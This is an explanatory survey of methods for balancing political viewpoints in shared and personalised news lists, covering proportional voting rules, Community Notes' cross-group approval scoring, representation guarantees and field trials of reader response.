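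Sixty readers earn a credit in two-thirds of the time that 40 readers need. If ties go to the left, the order in the running example is

L R L L R L R L L R.

The top two articles include one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, the top five include three left-leaning and two right-leaning, and all ten include six and four. By the logarithmic formula for attention, the left-leaning articles get 64% of readers' attention, compared with 73% if all six came first. The method uses no political labels, so labelling errors cannot affect it, and a right-leaning article gets a slot only if readers want it. Without labels, the method also cannot guarantee a particular political split. A platform that wanted five articles of each leaning would have to add a quota for each list length, such as at least two of each in the top five.

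According to *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026), a single ranking can satisfy proportionality for solid coalitions at every length. It sometimes cannot do the same for a stronger guarantee called Rank-PJR+, even though a separate list for each length could. Solid Coalition Refinement guarantees proportionality for solid coalitions and never drops an article as the list grows, which STV may do. However, Kwacz and colleagues found that when Solid Coalition Refinement is used with approval votes, it can give large groups surprisingly little satisfaction on average, and it sometimes picks a list when another would be better for some readers and worse for nobody.

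Readers may also have seen some articles before they open the list. *Dynamic Proportional Rankings* deals with a similar problem in live question sessions, where a moderator may pick any question from a ranking and the software then re-ranks the rest. Under one of its methods, supporters of a question that was already picked start the new ranking with a debt. Suppose a news app sends everyone an alert about a left-leaning article. The 60 readers who like it share the debt for it, so the 40 who like right-leaning articles reach a full credit first, and a right-leaning article goes to the top of the list.

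The paper contrasts this with SpeakUp, an app in which people tag their questions with attributes such as gender, and the moderator can filter for those that have had too little attention. Tags can miss important groups and require people to reveal sensitive information. But the label-free methods can have the odd effect of moving an article down the list even though a reader who wants it has had nothing. Suppose one reader approves only article a, three approve only b, and three approve both a and c. Article a starts at the top. If the editor uses c, b moves above a because the three readers who approve only b have had nothing, although the reader who approves only a has had nothing either.

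### Balance over several days

On the 80/20 site with a four-slot list, right-leaning readers have no proportional claim on any single day. A platform can deal with this by remembering past lists. In 2020 Lackner introduced "perpetual voting", in which the same people vote repeatedly and the rule takes earlier results into account. One of his rules, described in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025), gives each voter a weight of

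1 ÷ (1 + s),

where s is the number of earlier decisions that satisfied them. If each slot counts as a decision, the 80 left-leaning readers start with a total weight of 80, which falls to 40, 26.7 and 20 as they win the first three slots. They are then level with the 20 right-leaning readers. Over five days, the 20 slots split 16 to 4.

Articles that everyone likes can upset this balance. In the 60/40 example, after one left-leaning article the weights are 30 and 40, so a right-leaning article should come next. Suppose the site first publishes ten reports on a storm that please all 100 readers. The weights are now 60 ÷ 12 = 5 and 40 ÷ 11 = 3.6, and five more left-leaning articles appear before a right-leaning one. Lackner proposed a fairness test under which decisions that satisfy everyone should not affect later ones, and this rule fails it. A platform could avoid the problem by leaving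 articles that everyone likes out of the count.

Another difficulty is that someone who has not visited for a month has seen nothing they liked, so their weight stays high while a daily reader's falls. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) studies this problem in several voting rules, including Perpetual Quota, which compares the number of times each voter has been satisfied to the number of times they were due to be. The paper proposes artificial delegates to vote on behalf of absent people. A news site that used them would again have to estimate the votes of silent readers.

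Political quotas can also run over a week. A site that reserves 35 of its 70 weekly slots for each side could show eight articles from one side and two from the other on the day of a right-wing scandal, then restore the balance later in the week. This leaves room to give major stories due weight, but someone who visits only that day sees an unbalanced list. Editors could also meet the target by saving one side's articles for Sunday, when few people are reading.

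Platforms can also track which articles have had too little exposure. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (Hausladen, 2026) tested this idea in a simulation of Munich's 2025 vote on local projects, with 459 proposals and 7,134 residents. The ranking boosts any proposal that people have seen less than half as often as the average one. The quality of the final top 20 held up or even improved when Hausladen made the less visible proposals worse on average, because residents still had to support a proposal before it could advance. The simulation assumes that people recognise quality, which makes this result more likely. It also covers a trial period before a vote, whereas on a news list the slot is itself what articles compete for.

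### Agents for each fairness goal

Burke and colleagues' idea of treating fairness concerns as voters has become a working system. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) describes its "fairness agents", small programs that each represent one goal. Each agent has three functions. The first measures how fair recent recommendations have been to its goal, the second measures how well the goal suits the user who has just arrived, and the third ranks the items. The system uses the first two to decide, sometimes by lottery, which agents take part, then combines their rankings with the user's own preferences. A goal that has done badly lately can have a better chance of taking part, though agents do not pay for influence.

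The system produces a separate list for each user. A platform-wide list has no particular user to match, so which agents take part would depend only on the record of past lists. One agent might track the political split over the past week, and another the number of readers who found nothing they liked.

The result then depends heavily on how the platform combines the rankings. Suppose the balance agent adds 30 points to every right-leaning article whenever recent lists have leaned left. In the running example, right-leaning articles rise from 40 points to 70 and overtake the left-leaning ones, which have 60. The list switches from ten left-leaning articles to ten right-leaning ones, and some days later it switches back. The lists may be perfectly balanced on average over a month, although no single list is. Replacing the sum with a proportional voting rule could prevent this, but the design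 itself guarantees nothing to readers or to either side on a given day.

*FAIRGate* (2026) limits such an agent to choosing a fairness policy for each list from a fixed menu, and the system checks the repaired list before delivering it. The paper argues that without this limit, a language model can make unstable or unsupported judgments about fairness. For political news, a menu is also useful because the platform can publish it.

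### Publishers who adapt

Any rule that uses labels gives publishers a reason to want a particular label. If 160 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning articles compete for a list with five slots for each side, a left-leaning article has on average a 1 in 32 chance of a slot, compared with 1 in 8 for a right-leaning one. If the platform labels articles using word lists, a publisher can add a few conservative phrases. If it labels them using ratings of outlets, a company can start a second brand. There seems to be no study of publishers doing this to get onto a balanced list, but such quotas are still rare on news sites.

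People do adapt to simpler rankings. Munich let residents sort proposals by number of comments, and Hausladen found that the share of comments posted by people on their own proposals rose from 13% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. One account posted about 40% of all comments in 2026, mostly on its own proposals and those of one other account.

A published rule can remove some of these incentives. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes one for deliberative polling, in which people read arguments before they give an opinion. The rule shows the top K arguments from each side, which amounts to a quota. An argument's score depends on its own endorsements and on those of the arguments it supports or rebuts. Links to an argument don't raise its score, so nobody gains by creating hundreds of pages that link to their own argument. However, attaching a weak argument to a popular one does seem to raise the weak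 one's score, so someone still has to check that a supposed rebuttal really is one.

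## Choosing items approved across political groups

Quotas can fill a list with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, but each article may still please one side and irritate the other. A platform can instead choose articles by cross-group approval, also called bridging or diverse approval, a score that is high only when readers from every political group approve of the article. Computing the score doesn't require labels for articles, but the platform has to know or infer each reader's political group.

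### The lowest approval rate

The simplest version scores an article by its approval rate in the group that likes it least:

cross-group approval = the lowest value, across all groups, of (readers in the group who approve the article ÷ readers in the group).

Suppose a site has 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning readers, and some of them like articles from outside their own camp.

| Article | Approvals on the left | Approvals on the right | Total approval | Lowest rate | Product of rates |
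|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column attacking the right | 54 (90%) | 2 (5%) | 56 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Column attacking the left | 3 (5%) | 36 (90%) | 39 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Report on a rail strike | 30 (50%) | 20 (50%) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Investigation into hospital waiting times | 24 (40%) | 36 (90%) | 60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The opinion column attacking the right ranks second by total approval but ties for last by lowest group approval rate. The table's final column multiplies the groups' rates, which *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) gives as one way to rank posts. This method ranks the hospital investigation above the rail report because strong support on one side can partly make up for weaker support on the other.

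Both versions give each group the same weight, whatever its size. On a site with 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning readers, one more approval raises the left's approval rate by 1.25 percentage points and the right's by 5. Each right-leaning reader therefore has up to four times as much influence as a left-leaning one. A minority of readers can also keep an article's score low. If 15 of the 20 right-leaning readers refuse to approve anything critical of their party, no such article can score above 0.25.

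The score can't help choose between articles when none of them appeals to both sides. In the original running example, every article appeals to only one side, so they all score zero.

### Community Notes

The best-known use of cross-group approval is to choose notes on posts rather than news. On X, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), before March 2022 X showed a note only if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, and those raters could all come from one political side.

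X now looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It does not ask raters about their politics, but infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the basic model, a version of matrix factorisation:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and each rater and note has a position given by a single number. Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and half of them are at +1 and half at −1. If only the raters at +1 find a note helpful, a note position of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 0 fit the ratings exactly. If everyone finds it helpful, the best fit is a position near 0 and a score near 0.5. X requires a score of at least 0.40, among other conditions.

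The model also limits how much one-sided turnout can raise a note's helpfulness value. It penalizes large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large position values, so it attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can. If hundreds of raters at +1 all find a note helpful and nobody at −1 rates it, the note's helpfulness value is only about 0.08.

After the switch to the new rule, a smaller share of notes received a verdict. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch. They found that contributors divided less clearly into two camps, even though the negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators rated the later notes higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The volunteers and the platform were changing at the same time, so the new rule may not explain all of these results.

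By 2026 the system was large but still published few of its notes. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 212.9 million ratings and found that X publishes 10.85% of notes. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a published note appears on average 26 hours after the post, while half of all reposts happen within about six hours. A news list could not wait that long for approvals, so it would have to predict them. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May.

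Meta has replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with a similar programme, and in September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the US midterms. About a quarter concerned US politics, so agreement on political subjects is possible. However, many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts.

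Most false political posts still carry no note. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found none on 93.1% of the false midterm claims it identified on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 20.5% of the X posts and 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had debunked. These figures are weak evidence about the scoring rule, since a post may lack a note simply because nobody wrote one.

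*Community Notes* (2025) cites more direct evidence from a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. Mündges argues that requiring this agreement gives partisans a veto over notes they dislike. A veto does less harm on a news list because the platform can show another article, whereas vetoing a note leaves a false post uncorrected. But if the list loses every article that one side dislikes, it may have little political news left.

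### From notes to posts

Platforms have made less use of cross-group approval for ordinary posts. Facebook has used it to rank comments. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported that in June 2025 X began a small pilot in which Community Notes contributors rated everyday posts, to help develop an algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives. According to Social Media Today, X said these ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help to "spotlight" posts with cross-group approval.

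The closest thing to a live test on news is an experiment with personal feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. For 1,433 participants, the extension replaced posts about political or social issues with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Hostility between the parties fell slightly in this group, but the change was not statistically significant. Participants also spent significantly less time on X. Because the experiment relied on the model's predictions, real votes from both sides might have selected quite different posts.

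### The objection from committed readers

Choosing articles by cross-group approval can fill a list with ones that most readers don't want. Suppose 12 of the 60 left-leaning readers and 8 of the 40 right-leaning readers approve the same ten moderate articles. Each article has 20% approval on both sides, so it scores 0.20. All 60 left-leaning readers also approve a left-leaning column, and all 40 right-leaning readers approve a right-leaning one, but both columns score zero. The platform picks the ten moderate articles, so 80 of the 100 readers get nothing they approve, although the two columns alone would have given every reader an article they approve.

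Revel and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their analogy is a platform for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, where the only posts both sides approve of are about a man who played for both teams. Those posts would dominate, although most fans came to read about their own team.

The evidence so far suggests that the score does not reward vague wording, even though people can agree with a vague statement while understanding it differently. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored statements from four Polis discussions by the lower of their approval rates in two opinion groups. More ambiguous statements did not reliably score higher in any discussion. But these were short policy statements, and a news article can be bland in other ways, such as by avoiding subjects people argue about.

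The choice of groups matters too. An article about vaccines might please the half of each political side that trusts health officials and anger the other half. It would score 0.50, the same as the rail report, even though it divides readers sharply. Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar divide on X. It is largely separate from left and right, and they interpret it as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also barely divided them on trust, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on trust. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful.

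### Adding a guarantee of representation

Revel and colleagues still seek the highest-scoring list but require it to satisfy JR, which means that in any group of n/k readers who all approve the same item, at least one must approve something on the list. Finding that list is NP-hard, so they use GreedyCC. Like the simple method for satisfying JR, it repeatedly adds the most-approved item and sets aside its supporters, but it stops once no item has n/k supporters among the remaining readers. The list then already satisfies JR, and the platform fills the other slots with the highest-scoring items, regardless of who approves them.

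In the example with ten moderate articles, n/k is 10. GreedyCC adds the left-leaning column, which represents 60 readers, and then the right-leaning one, which represents the other 40. Eight moderate articles fill the rest of the list. The total score falls from 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 to 8 × 0.20 = 1.6, and the number of readers with no article they approve of falls from 80 to zero. The price of JR is 2.0 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25.

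No example with two such groups and ten slots can have a higher price. Suppose readers form γ (gamma) groups, fewer than the number of slots, and the members of each group all approve at least one item in common. One such item per group represents everybody, so γ slots are enough for JR. The platform can give the other k − γ slots to its highest-scoring items, which have at least (k − γ)/k of the best possible total. Therefore

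price of JR ≤ k ÷ (k − γ).

This bound holds for any way of scoring items one by one, not just cross-group approval. With two groups, it is 1.25 for ten slots but 2 for four slots, because representation then takes up half the list. A short list, such as a phone widget, would therefore lose more of its score than a full page.

Without such groups, requiring JR can reduce the highest possible score for cross-group approval by a factor of up to k. Suppose a site has ten slots (k = 10) and 101 readers. Ninety-nine of them form nine groups of 11. The members of each group are on the same political side and approve only one article, which nobody else approves. The last two readers, one from each side, approve the same ten other articles. Only those ten score above zero, so they fill the list when JR isn't required, and the other 99 readers get no article they approve. JR requires an article for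 each of the nine groups, which leaves one slot for a high-scoring article and cuts the total score to a tenth.

If items that nobody approves score zero, requiring a list of k items to satisfy JR lowers the best possible total score by at most a factor of k, because some list that satisfies JR always includes the highest-scoring item. This limit does not hold for a score based only on an item's text, since the items needed to represent groups of readers may score almost nothing.

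Members of real groups rarely all agree on even one article. In simulations with two opposed camps, Revel and colleagues varied how closely members shared their camp's tastes. The price was close to 1 when tastes were similar, rose as they diverged, and fell again once they were so scattered that few large groups had anything in common.

### A test on comments about campus protests

Revel and colleagues tested the method on comments from two sessions held in the summer of 2024 on Remesh, a service that collects people's opinions and lets them vote on one another's. About 300 Americans took part in each session. They answered ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble, and 105 to 310 people answered each one. The researchers selected eight comments for each question.

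They used three scores, the first of which was total approval, which they call engagement. The second was approval across groups of people who described themselves as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The third was the average of seven ratings from Perspective API, a Google tool that assesses a comment's text for qualities such as curiosity, reasoning and respect. A participant counted as unrepresented if they approved none of the eight comments.

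| Score | Unrepresented, highest-scoring eight | Unrepresented, with GreedyCC | Questions where the highest-scoring eight already satisfied JR | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 | 1.05 |
| Cross-group approval | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 | 1.06 |
| Text ratings | 5% | 2% | 10 of 10 | 1.18 |

The new lists kept about 94% of the original cross-group score (a price of 1.06). The bound for three groups and eight slots is 1.6, so the loss was far below the worst case. On every question, GreedyCC needed only one or two comments to satisfy JR, which left at least six slots for the highest-scoring comments. Representation improved in all three political groups, even though GreedyCC did not use political labels.

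Choosing comments by cross-group approval alone was only slightly better at reaching people than choosing them by total approval. For a question about how to limit inappropriate protests, one of the eight comments chosen by cross-group approval was the single word "Depends." Another rejected the idea that a protest can be inappropriate, so high-scoring comments were not always mild.

Some of the improvement came from GreedyCC's preference for widely approved comments rather than from JR. On five questions, the eight comments with the highest cross-group approval already satisfied JR but left 10% of people unrepresented, and GreedyCC cut that share to 3%. On the other five, the share fell from 21% to 4%. The same preference explains why the price for text ratings was 1.18, even though every highest-scoring list already satisfied JR and the true price was therefore 1. A platform that wanted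 only JR could check the highest-scoring list first and keep it if it satisfied JR.

The test is limited as evidence about news lists. Comments are short opinions on one question, while news articles cover many subjects and may appeal to people for reasons other than agreement. Each participant voted on only a few comments, and Remesh predicted the rest. The researchers counted a comment as approved if the predicted chance of agreement was above 50%, then used these approvals both to choose the lists and to judge them. They also reranked old comments without showing the new lists to anyone, and call for live trials.

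The method also doesn't guarantee balanced content. In the example with two columns and eight moderate articles, all eight could come from left-leaning newspapers. The list would then lean left nine to one by label, even though readers from both sides approve most of it. A platform that wanted a particular split would have to add a political quota, which could mean giving up more on other goals.

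### Comparing ways to choose opinions

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares methods of choosing comments on six of the same ten questions. It classes two of the questions as controversial because five comments picked at random left more than 20% of people unrepresented. On these, choosing comments by total approval represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Choosing by cross-group approval consistently did better than total approval, but usually not as well as methods designed for representation.

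No method was best at everything. Cross-group approval selected the comments with the broadest agreement, as expected. A method that spread its choices across the range of opinion covered the most views and chose the fewest near-duplicates, but it guaranteed nothing to any group of people. Hafid and colleagues consider cross-group approval a strong compromise, with the drawback that it requires information about people's politics.

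They did not test cross-group approval combined with JR, as Revel and colleagues propose. Their version of JR filled the leftover slots at random rather than by cross-group approval.

They also object that one or two comments can be enough to satisfy JR. They tested "balanced" JR, which assigns each person to one selected comment and gives every comment an equal number of people, much as the Monroe rule does. If at least n/k people all approve some comment, that comment must be on the list with at least one of them assigned to it. On a ten-article list for the 60/40 audience, balanced JR would prevent one left-leaning article from representing all 60 left-leaning readers.

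Hafid and colleagues' method adds a preference for comments that different people approve. It usually represented the most people in lists of two or three comments. With longer lists, choosing for variety alone sometimes did better than JR or its balanced version, so the advantage may not hold for a list of ten.

They repeated most of the comparison on British data with no predicted votes, and the methods designed for representation again did well. But that data came from 174 groups of five people, each choosing among five opinions, and had no political labels. The repeat therefore left out cross-group approval, whose results depend entirely on Remesh's predicted votes.

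## Separate lists for different readers, and how readers respond to balance

The two demands conflict because everyone has to share the same few slots. If a platform gives each reader a separate list, an article chosen for one reader no longer takes a slot from another. In the running example, 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning readers each approve only the ten articles from their own side. With separate ten-article lists, every reader can get ten articles they approve, for a total approval of 1,000, compared with 600 for the most popular shared list. But readers on opposite sides would then have no articles in common.

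Most proposals for separate lists try to keep some balance or common ground. The table compares three of these proposals to a shared 5/5 list.

| Design | Left-leaning reader sees (left/right) | Right-leaning reader sees (left/right) | Total approval | Articles in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared list, split evenly | 5/5 | 5/5 | 500 | 10 |
| Four shared slots, split evenly, plus six personal ones | 8/2 | 2/8 | 800 | 4 |
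| Personal lists with at most 80% from one side | 8/2 | 2/8 | 800 | 0 to 4 |
| Personal lists that match the audience only in total | 10/0 | 0/10 | 1,000 | 0 |

### A shared core with personal slots

A news site can show everyone the same few stories at the top and fill the rest of the page to suit each reader. If s of the ten slots are shared and split evenly between the sides, each reader in the example approves 10 − s/2 articles, or half an article fewer for each shared slot. On the site with 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning readers, a page with four shared slots gets 800 approvals, the same number as the most popular shared list, and its shared stories are still balanced.

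The platform still has to choose the core, so some of the conflict remains. A short core can also be worse for minorities. For example, the 20 right-leaning readers are too few to have a proportional claim to even one of four shared slots.

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a page of this kind at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. Editors place the first four articles and three or four others further down. They also choose the pool of articles from which software fills most of the remaining positions. The software used to score every article from 0 to 100, based on its popularity, its recency and news value, and how often people clicked on it when they saw it. In the new version, that score counts for 80% and a prediction of the reader's own interest for 20%.

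Suppose article A has a general score of 70 and article B has 60. For a reader whose predicted interest is 20 in A and 80 in B, A gets 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 and B gets 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64, so B moves ahead. Personal interest can overturn a lead in general score of at most 25 points, which keeps the biggest stories near the top for almost everyone.

Aftenposten randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to the old or new version on their phones for 34 days, starting in late November 2023. The share of displayed articles that people opened rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, mainly because they scrolled past fewer articles, since clicks per reader rose by only about 1%. The newspaper kept the new version.

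Holzleitner and colleagues also expect personalisation to leave readers better informed. On an average day, the software showed 245 different articles to the group with personalised pages and 142 to the other group. The personalised group's articles were also spread more evenly across the newspaper's sections. But these figures pool everyone in a group. If half the readers saw only sport and the other half only culture, the group's articles would be more varied than those any one reader saw.

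Some of the changes may also matter for public debate. Local news from Oslo fell from the third most displayed section to the eighth, and politics dropped out of the top ten while football entered it. The opinion section Debatt rose from eighth to sixth. Nobody measured the political leaning of the articles.

The analysis left out the articles that editors had placed, so it can't show whether people kept reading the shared core. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 test at Google News that gives some reason to doubt that they did. Among 10,000 users, a better recommendation method got 30% more clicks on personal recommendations, but total clicks on the homepage did not rise. The personal section had apparently drawn clicks away from the shared sections.

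Publishers who want to try this design have little research to guide them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes building POPROX, a daily newsletter of Associated Press articles that researchers can use for experiments. The team found few methods for combining the "Top News" and "For You" sections that many news apps have. The standard offline tests assume a single list, so a newsletter with several sections would be hard to evaluate, and the team settled on one personalized list for each reader.

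### Limits on how one-sided a feed may be

Another design has no shared slots but limits how far each feed can lean. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, start from a common way of learning what people like. The system shows a reader an article, records whether the reader clicks, and gradually shows more of whatever gets clicks. Left alone, it can end up drawing every article from one political side. Their method sets a minimum ℓ and a maximum u for each side:

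ℓ ≤ chance that the next article comes from that side ≤ u.

With a maximum of 75% for both Republican- and Democratic-leaning articles, a Republican's feed is at least a quarter Democratic-leaning on average. The limit applies to the chance that each article leans a given way, so a single page can exceed it. If the system draws ten articles independently at the 75% maximum, all ten will come from the favoured side on about one page in 18 (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6%). A news site that wanted a firm limit would have to count the articles from each side on every page.

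The method also lost some revenue, which the researchers measured by clicks and similar feedback. Their tests suggest, as a rule of thumb, that limits of 20% and 80% would reduce revenue by about 8%. In the running example, the same limits reduce approvals by 20%, because readers there like nothing from the other side. The researchers used one existing dataset and one artificial one. They did not show the feeds to readers, whose habits might have changed in response.

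Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization*, built a working prototype for American news searches. It labels each article with AllSides' rating of its publisher, starts with the most popular articles, and adapts to the reader's clicks. By default, it keeps the share of liberal articles between 20% and 80%. A second feed beside it has no such limits, so users can watch it drift to one side as they click. Users can also change the limits themselves. Kapoor and colleagues leave open how a platform should set them, since asking each reader may not always be practical or desirable.

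A personal feed can meet label-based limits without offering real variety more easily than a shared list can. The system fills a left-leaning reader's two right-leaning slots with the right-leaning articles that reader is most likely to click. If conservatives have written columns endorsing the left's candidate, the system will tend to pick those. Right-leaning readers could see this on a shared list and complain, but they don't see other people's personal feeds.

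*Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a method that estimates each reader's leaning from the articles they have read, finds the people whose leanings differ most from theirs, and recommends articles those people enjoyed. Conservative columns that only left-leaning readers like would therefore rarely qualify. But Earl and colleagues tested the method on simulated readers with fixed tastes. In one example, a liberal has a 94% chance of reading a very liberal article about abortion and a 10% chance of reading a very conservative one. Because the reader's tastes are fixed, the simulation cannot show whether seeing the conservative article would change the reader's mind or drive the reader away.

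### Balance across all feeds

*Improving social media for democratic discourse*, a 2026 white paper from a neuroscience lab at Columbia University, proposes "population-representative feeds". These would match the political views in the posts people see to the views of all users, so that a group could not gain visibility just by posting more. A platform could enforce the match in every feed or only across all feeds together.

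If every feed has to match the audience's political mix, each reader in the running example sees six left-leaning articles and four right-leaning ones. Total approval is then 520, the same as for a shared 6/4 list. Personalisation can help if tastes vary within each side, since two left-leaning readers can get different left-leaning articles. Right-leaning readers still get only four articles from their own side.

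Matching only the total leaves the platform much more freedom, perhaps too much. If left-leaning readers see only left-leaning articles and right-leaning readers see only right-leaning ones, the platform displays 600 left-leaning articles and 400 right-leaning ones, which matches the audience exactly. The white paper expresses the hope that moderate opinions would gain visibility in every group, but the rule doesn't require it. If 40% of users are moderates, the platform can meet the target by showing moderate posts only to them.

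The white paper also suggests giving each user a control that runs from 0, for no rebalancing, to 1, for a fully representative feed. Users' choices can make the total across all feeds unrepresentative. Suppose all the left-leaning readers choose 0 and all the right-leaning ones choose 1. The first group sees ten left-leaning articles each and the second sees six, so left-leaning articles fill 840 of the 1,000 slots, although only 60% of the site's readers lean left. To correct the total, the platform would have to override some users' choices.

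Both versions require the platform to estimate the political views of every user and every post. The white paper acknowledges this and also says that people may dislike a representative feed. It includes no test of the idea.

### What a common list provides

A shared list gives people the same starting point for a conversation, even if they disagree about every article on it. In a manifesto from a workshop of computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers, Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) argue that varied news helps a society develop shared knowledge and cohesion. They also warn that pursuing variety uncritically can fragment and polarise the news. Personal lists make this more likely, because each reader's list can be varied and still differ from everyone else's. Earl and colleagues point to earlier research in which a single varied list for everyone increased the variety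 within each reader's list and reduced the differences between readers' lists.

Personal lists are also harder for outsiders to check. Bandy and Diakopoulos could record Apple News' shared sections with one simulated phone and a few dozen screenshots. An audit of personal lists needs data from many real users, or access to the platform's records.

Publishers may also change what they produce. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which users and creators influence one another's opinions. When the system gives each user the closest match to their own opinion, the creators drift into separate clusters. Considering a wider circle of the user's contacts reduces the clustering but lowers satisfaction. The model assumes that creators move towards their audience's views, which a newspaper with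 a firm editorial line might not do.

### Readers of a newspaper with one homepage

Researchers who calculate a satisfaction score from past clicks assume that readers' tastes will stay the same when the list changes. To find out how readers respond, researchers have to change what readers see or find a case where it changed for other reasons.

The closest evidence for a platform-wide list comes from a major European newspaper whose homepage was the same for everyone, apart from one personalised box near the bottom. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller (2026) followed its registered users for 40 weeks in the late 2010s and used week-to-week changes in what it published. If the newspaper ran more polarising articles about economics one week, people who usually read about economics would be more exposed to them than people who usually read about culture. Comparing these readers helps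 separate the effect of what the newspaper published from the effect of what readers chose. Editors planned topics at weekly meetings according to news value, and Yan and Miller found no sign that the editors were reacting to earlier reader demand.

When the newspaper published more articles from the side opposite a reader's usual one, that reader read more of them, at least in proportion to the extra supply. This held for the economy, globalisation and the environment, the three subjects on which the newspaper covered both sides. The pattern suggests that readers do not simply skip the other side's articles on a shared page.

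However, these readers had chosen a newspaper known for covering a range of positions, and registered users probably read more than occasional visitors. People who come to a news app for one side's view might respond differently. The study also measured only what people read and did not measure whether it made them more tolerant.

Yan and Miller's other main result is that articles with emotional, us-against-them language increased the time people spent on the site but not the number who subscribed. During a national election, such articles reduced subscriptions and made existing subscribers more likely to leave. Yan and Miller estimated that one extra click lowered the chance of subscribing that week by 1.6 percentage points. Only 0.63% of readers subscribed in a typical week, so the average reader's chance could not have fallen that much. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable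 than its size.

This pattern did not vary with readers' politics, so it is useful to anyone who runs a shared list. An editor who fills a 5/5 quota with angry columns from both sides may gain clicks but lose subscribers. Calmer articles could meet the same quota without that risk.

### The Blendle trial

The largest trial of varied viewpoints on a news app took place on Blendle, a Dutch service that sells articles from many publishers. Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, randomly divided 2,076 users into two groups for two weeks. Below each of 24 articles, one group saw three recommendations chosen only for relevance, and the other saw three chosen to differ as much as possible in viewpoint.

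Their software compared how opinion pieces defined a problem, what they blamed for it, how they judged it morally and what remedy they proposed. It used the structure of each article to predict where these parts would appear. For example, remedies usually come in the last paragraphs.

Mulder and colleagues concluded that reading behaviour was largely comparable. That is a fair description of what people did after opening an article, since there was no significant difference in how often they finished a recommended article or marked it as a favourite. It is a generous description of whether they opened the articles at all. The number of clicks per set of three recommendations fell from 0.31 to 0.25, a statistically significant drop of about a fifth. Clicks per recommended article fell by a similar proportion, from 0.11 to 0.087, although that difference could be due to chance.

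The drop may be due mostly to lower relevance rather than to viewpoint. In an earlier offline test, moving from the most relevant recommendations to the most varied ones cut the relevance score from 0.58 to 0.27. The trial used the most varied setting, so many recommendations were probably less related to the article people had just read. A platform-wide list does not have to match a previous article, so it could include varied viewpoints without this loss. A less varied setting might have kept more clicks, but the researchers did not have time to test one.

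The trial has other limits. It included only people who had recently clicked on at least four recommendations, and 18 of the 24 articles were about the coronavirus. It covered opinion pieces but did not measure whether they leaned left or right. Still, it is better evidence than a previous study with 15 participants, in which about two-thirds chose a relevant article over a more varied one. Those participants had to pick one, while Blendle's users did not know they were in an experiment and could ignore both.

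Presentation seems to matter as well. In the group with varied viewpoints, people were more likely to open articles with a picture or with more favourites from other users. Neither pattern was significant in the other group. Editors of a shared list could add pictures to articles that present unfamiliar viewpoints, though people may have opened articles with more favourites because those articles were better.

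Click counts also leave out people who read only the headlines, which Higley and colleagues say is common among newsletter readers. They might learn from a balanced list without opening anything. Others may not notice the balance. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* describes a 2024 study by Joris and colleagues in which people saw more varied viewpoints but did not feel that their reading was more varied. A platform that wants readers to trust its balance may therefore have to tell them the list is balanced.

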